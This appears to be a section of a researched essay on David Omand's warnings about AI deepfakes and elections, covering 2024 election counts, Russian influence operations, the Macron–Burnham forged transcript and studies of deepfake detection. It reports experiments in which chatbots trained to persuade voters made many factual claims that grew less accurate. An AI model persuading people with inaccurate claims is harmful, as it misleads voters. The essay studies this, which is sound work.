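Omand does not seem to have applied this to a deepfake, but it is easy to do. Suppose that two days before a general election a recording appears in which a party leader seems to promise donors a cut in pensions. If nobody has prepared, the usual responses don't work. A platform deletes one copy while others spread through private groups, broadcasters worry that reporting the denial will publicise the recording, and the ministers who would normally speak for the government are themselves candidates. If the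 parties, platforms and broadcasters have already agreed whom to call, who will examine a suspect recording and who will announce the result, they can handle the same fake as an emergency.

An election also removes most of the time that Omand's model allows. He describes an arc in which leaders notice the problem, mobilise, find a way through, clear up and answer for what happened. A company can spend weeks on this. If a fake is released on the Tuesday before a Thursday election, the vote goes ahead whether or not anyone has found a way through. Leaders answer for what happened only after people can no longer change their votes, so almost all the useful work has to happen beforehand.

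His advice on what to say in a crisis is harder to follow here. In 2021 he wanted false stories rebutted very rapidly, but on the podcast he warned leaders against trying to spin their way out, since "the first things you say may well turn out to be untrue". Experts may not be able to settle whether a recording is genuine within two days. The party leader knows whether she said the words, but voters have good reason to doubt her denial. An independent body might be more credible but would not know the answer. Omand is probably right that people should tell the truth and say when they don't know, but "we cannot yet confirm this" is a weak reply to a vivid recording. He adds that an existing reputation for honesty earns "a little bit of slack".

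Another of his tools shows how much preparation might be needed. For CONTEST, the British counterterrorism strategy that he designed in 2002–03, he borrowed an equation for risk from the City of London, and it can be written as:

expected harm = likelihood × vulnerability × impact

The aim was to reduce likelihood, vulnerability and impact rather than rely only on catching terrorists. For election fakes, generative AI mainly raises the likelihood of an attempt, while preparation lowers vulnerability and impact. For illustration, if attempts became ten times as common and preparation halved both vulnerability and impact, the expected harm would still be two and a half times as great (10 × ½ × ½). The equation may overstate the danger, because fakes compete for attention and the tenth in a week will probably do less damage than the first. Even so, modest improvements in resilience could fall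 short if AI makes attacks much more frequent.

The publisher's summary of the book also distinguishes "sudden impact" crises from "slow burn" ones, which build for years while people ignore the signs. A fake released on the eve of a vote is a sudden crisis, while a gradual loss of confidence in what is true is a slow one that a plan for election week would do little to address.

### Later remarks

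Omand appears to have made no public comment on any particular deepfake, or on AI's role in the British and American elections of 2024. In 2025 his writing moved back towards espionage. In *The espionage revolution*, written for Engelsberg Ideas when Metreweli was about to take over MI6, he finds it "difficult to see how" intelligence officers could make sense of the growing volume of material without advanced AI. He does not discuss disinformation in that article. This is a stronger endorsement of the technology than he gave in 2023, when he presented it as a convenience for analysts. In *The enduring value of secret intelligence*, also from 2025, he says that agencies must detect when an adversary is using "deception and fake information", but does not mention AI-made fakes.

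In March 2026, Dominic Bowen, the host of the International Risk Podcast, asked Omand how intelligence work could withstand deepfakes, synthetic media and the amplification that AI brings. Omand answered with a case from before the Iraq war. A defector told German intelligence that Saddam Hussein had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and the Germans passed this to the United States and Britain. The man was credible because he had worked on Saddam's earlier weapons programme, but he wanted an American invasion and invented much of his account, which was what the Pentagon wanted to hear. Omand advised putting aside what you hope to find in the information and resisting the temptation to explain away details that don't fit.

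By choosing a case that didn't involve AI, Omand treats deepfakes as another form of an old deception, telling people what they secretly want to believe. That advice will still apply as the fakes improve. But Bowen had asked about deception on an industrial scale, and Omand replied with a single source whom professionals had months to check and still misjudged. If fakes succeed through wishful thinking, most of the people they convince will already have disliked the target, so fakes may harden opinions more often than they change votes.

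When Bowen asked which risks worried him most, Omand mentioned AI because language models can now write their own code, so that "you don't have to be an IT expert" to hold a company to ransom. He did not link AI to elections in his answer. He also named quantum computing, but called only climate change "existential".

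## What elections and experiments show about the warnings

Omand's Engelsberg essay claims that deepfakes are easier to make, that hostile states have more opportunity to interfere, and that people may lose confidence that they can tell truth from falsehood. The 2024 elections were the first big test of these claims. Stockwell (2025) reports in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* that almost two billion voters were due to go to the polls that year.

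### The cost of a fake

Omand was right about cost. In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire's Democratic primary received a phone call in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice, according to the Munich Security Conference. The voice asked them not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1.

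The saving over older methods may be small, however. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated that each deceptive item in their sample could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. The difference is minor for one recording, but a thousand recordings at $300 each would cost $300,000, against $1,000 at the magician's price. Kapoor and Narayanan priced items one at a time, so their estimate leaves out this saving on large volumes, which would matter most to a state.

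Most people who set out to deceive voters in 2024 used "cheap fakes" rather than AI. Cheap fakes are real footage that someone has slowed down, cut or misdescribed. In India, someone removed the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project in which cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-made content in the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

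The two best-known British fakes are audio recordings from late 2023. On 8 October, as the Labour Party conference opened, an account on X posted a clip in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to swear at his staff. Users played it more than a million times, although Conservative MPs joined Labour in warning that it was fake. In November a clip circulated in which Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, seemed to want Remembrance weekend events postponed so that a pro-Palestinian march could go ahead. Khan later told the BBC that it had nearly caused "serious disorder". Far-right counter-protesters did clash with police that weekend, but politicians had been arguing about the march for days, so it is impossible to tell how much the recording contributed.

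Nobody has publicly tied either clip to a foreign state. Both also appeared months before the next vote, which gave journalists and rivals plenty of time to debunk them, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a fake released on the eve of an election. But the Khan clip shows that a recording can be dangerous without changing any votes, because it could have led to fighting in the streets, a harm that a study of the election result would not measure.

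### Counting the fakes of 2024

In May 2024 researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) reported AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections. Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024) notes that the total included elections still to come in 2024, although TechInformed describes these as 112 elections "since January 2023". The resulting figure of 17% is therefore too low as a rate for elections already held.

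CETaS then studied the British general election that July. It confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes, Carter reports in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee, the Alan Turing Institute said it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods meaningfully affected any result in 2024. It gave two main reasons: there was little AI-made misleading material compared with other kinds, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with their message.

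The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Zurich, counted a broader range of incidents, so its figures do not necessarily contradict this. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, and 80% of those countries had at least one. According to its press release, *Global trend of widespread role of GenAI in national elections in 2024* (2025), IPIE used media reports to collect every reported political use of generative AI, including a party's targeting of its own voters, and a scientific panel vetted the results. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* wrongly describes all 215 as deepfake disinformation. Even on IPIE's broad definition, the average is only about four incidents per country.

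Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, including satire and chatbot errors. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and 19 of these seemed meant to improve the material. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics in a year of elections around the world.

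All these counts include only fakes that someone noticed, recognised as AI-made and reported, so they probably miss many that spread in private groups or in languages that few fact-checkers read. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their low number may partly reflect missing entries. The German Marshall Fund's list has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023.

A count also gives every fake equal weight. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. The party unexpectedly lost. The Munich Security Conference calls this perhaps the most concerning case, but says the recording's part in the defeat is uncertain. If it did change the outcome, it mattered more than everything else on these lists.

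### Why mass persuasion is hard, and what chatbots can do

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) explain why the predicted wave of AI persuasion did not arrive. Voters form their preferences over years, from party loyalties, their own circumstances and the people around them, and a single message seldom shifts them much. Messages also compete for limited attention, so people don't necessarily see more of them when more are produced. False stories find most of their audience among a minority who already want to believe them, so increasing the supply does little unless demand grows too.

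Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about demand, and it explains why crude fakes work. People scrutinise a claim less when it fits their views, so a clip from a video game can pass as war footage. The argument is also consistent with Eady and colleagues' finding that Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 went mostly to strong Republicans. But Kapoor and Narayanan say their analysis may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where the main parties can all reach voters and have already met the demand. A country with weak media and one well-funded party may be more exposed.

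*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives another reason for the shortage of convincing fakes. Influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because undisclosed fakes could get them into legal trouble and damage their reputations. These risks do much less to deter a foreign intelligence service than a consultant with a business to protect.

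Two large experiments published in December 2025 weaken part of the case for calm. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. Each participant chatted with one model, which tried to change their mind about one of 707 political issues. Compared with a control group, the average set-up moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive one by about 16. More than a third of the effect remained when the researchers followed up with some participants a month later.

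Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and telling it which strategy to use raised it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. This is a problem for Omand's remedy of clear thinking, because someone who asks for evidence will get plenty of it and cannot check it all during the conversation.

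In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether talking to an AI model could change voters' views of real candidates. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect researchers had measured for video advertisements in earlier American elections. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

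So a conversation can change minds, even about well-known candidates. But these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and they paid attention to an argument without interruption from the other side. A hostile state would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. If one voter in a hundred did so, and each moved by 4 points, the average across the electorate would move by 0.04 points. Simon and Altay's point about reach therefore still holds, but their point about stubborn voters looks weaker. The average shift could be much larger if someone slanted the answers of a chatbot that millions of people already consult.

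### Russian use of AI up to December 2026

Russian operators have taken the opportunity Omand described. In June 2024 Macron called a surprise election, and within two weeks a website named Vérité Cachée ("hidden truth") had appeared. It claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a Bugatti for €4.5 million. Its evidence was a forged invoice and a deepfake of a dealership employee describing the sale. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) identified the site as part of a Kremlin-linked operation that relied on AI-generated content.

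VIGINUM later found a counterfeit version of the newspaper France-Soir hosting an AI-dubbed video that falsely linked Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to Particle News' *France uncovers Russia-linked operation falsely tying Macron to Epstein*, investigators attributed the operation with high confidence to the Russia-linked networks Storm-1516 and CopyCop. The site came down after the real newspaper complained, but the video remained on X, even though attribution was far quicker than for the Macron leak.

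*MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia's Information War Against the West* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) describes two further cases. In July 2026 the British government said that Rybar, a Russian influence network, uses AI-generated content. In August OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a separate Russia-linked operation, which used AI to write social media posts and ran a website of copied or misattributed academic work. OpenAI judged that the operation had reached relatively small audiences. The company can see how people use its own models, but it can see much less of what operators do with open models on their own computers.

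Some of Russia's online disinformation doesn't require AI. Anyone can copy a newspaper's logo, for example. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) describes at least three fake stories within two weeks about possible candidates for France's April 2027 presidential election, some of them posing as the work of well-known French outlets.

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told the Doha Forum that Russia was spending more on misinformation. *Meanwhile in Ukraine* reports that she expects AI to allow personalised manipulation on a larger scale. The official text, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, includes the line "Technology makes deception cheap", which is close to what Omand has said since 2018. Her concern about AI went beyond elections, and the Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that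 she also wanted urgent safeguards to keep AI's capabilities under human control.

Metreweli may have access to secret evidence, but the public evidence only partly supports her emphasis on personalisation. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to individuals had a small effect.

### The Macron–Burnham transcript

Metreweli's example of a false story that week was a supposed transcript of a telephone call in which Macron and Burnham agree to keep Ukraine fighting until at least 2029 and to deprive Russia of Kaliningrad and Crimea. Meduza (2026) reconstructed how it spread. On 1 December an anonymous user of the blogging site Medium posted it in Japanese, with an English translation. The account had no other posts, and two days later it had 16 followers. At about 9 p.m. Moscow time on 2 December, two prominent pro-war writers mentioned the transcript within minutes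 of each other. The state news agencies RIA Novosti and TASS followed immediately, and by 9:27 the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman was denouncing the two leaders.

Russia then summoned the British and French ambassadors. Its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had "all grounds to believe the transcript is authentic" but offered no evidence, according to The New Indian Express' *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026). On 4 December Britain and France replied in *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (2026) that they "vehemently deny the existence of this call".

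Meduza's *How Russian propaganda is using a fake Macron–Burnham conversation to frighten Russians* (2026) traces the idea to the Agency for Social Design, a firm of political strategists who work for Russia's presidential administration. The claim relies on anonymous sources close to the Kremlin, one of whom said the aim was to sideline Europe in the peace talks.

No available evidence shows that AI produced the transcript. A person could have typed its two pages in an afternoon, just as a forger could produce the Zinoviev letter in the 1920s, so ease of production hardly mattered. The forgery spread because a state had news agencies, friendly bloggers and ministers ready to repeat it. This supports the view that distribution is the harder problem, one that Moscow has already solved inside Russia. The forgery did less well abroad. CBS News' *France, U.K. call Russia's claim of annexation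 discussion a "crude attempt"* (2026) reports that the transcript was widely dismissed as a fabrication.

Proving that the transcript was forged might not have made much difference, because better deepfake detection would not help against an official who doesn't care whether a document is real. Meduza reports that Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, conceded that the transcript could be fake but still raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

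### Whether people lose confidence

Omand's claim about confidence is that people may be unable to spot fakes and may also start to doubt what is genuine. Good evidence supports the first part. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies with more than 86,000 participants in total and found an average accuracy of about 55%, not reliably better than guessing.

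Such poor accuracy can also lead people to reject genuine recordings. If 5 of every 100 political recordings are fake and a listener judges each kind correctly 55% of the time, she will catch about 3 of the fakes and wrongly reject about 43 of the 95 genuine recordings. Real listeners are probably less suspicious, because most are not looking for fakes, whereas people in a detection study know that some items are false. But a campaign that teaches voters to distrust what they hear could lead them to reject more genuine recordings.

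In May 2024, right-wing accounts shared a video of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell telling a crowd that Britain must "keep going" with mass migration. It looked AI-made because her lips seemed out of time with her words and the BBC logo appeared to move. Verdict reports that the video was real but dated from a 2015 rally, and that people were presenting it as new. Someone who correctly decided that it was not a deepfake could still have been misled about when she said it.

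Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. More of them came away uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain had less trust in news on social media. This is the closest experimental support for Omand's fear, but it measured only reactions to one video soon after viewing. Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK* describes similar uncertainty during the 2024 campaign, when audiences were unsure whether viral content was authentic, and reports spikes in online harassment of the fakes' targets. The article found no sign that the fakes swayed many votes, and its greater concern is that harassment will discourage people from standing for office.

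Politicians can exploit this doubt, a benefit researchers call the "liar's dividend". In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who learned of a real scandal and then saw the politician dismiss it as misinformation. The false denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. Video still worked as proof at the time, but deepfakes have improved since, and the result may not hold once voters have seen enough of them.

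None of these studies can show a gradual loss of confidence across a society, which is what Omand fears most. Measuring it would take surveys of the same people over many years, and even then researchers would struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of ordinary political dishonesty.
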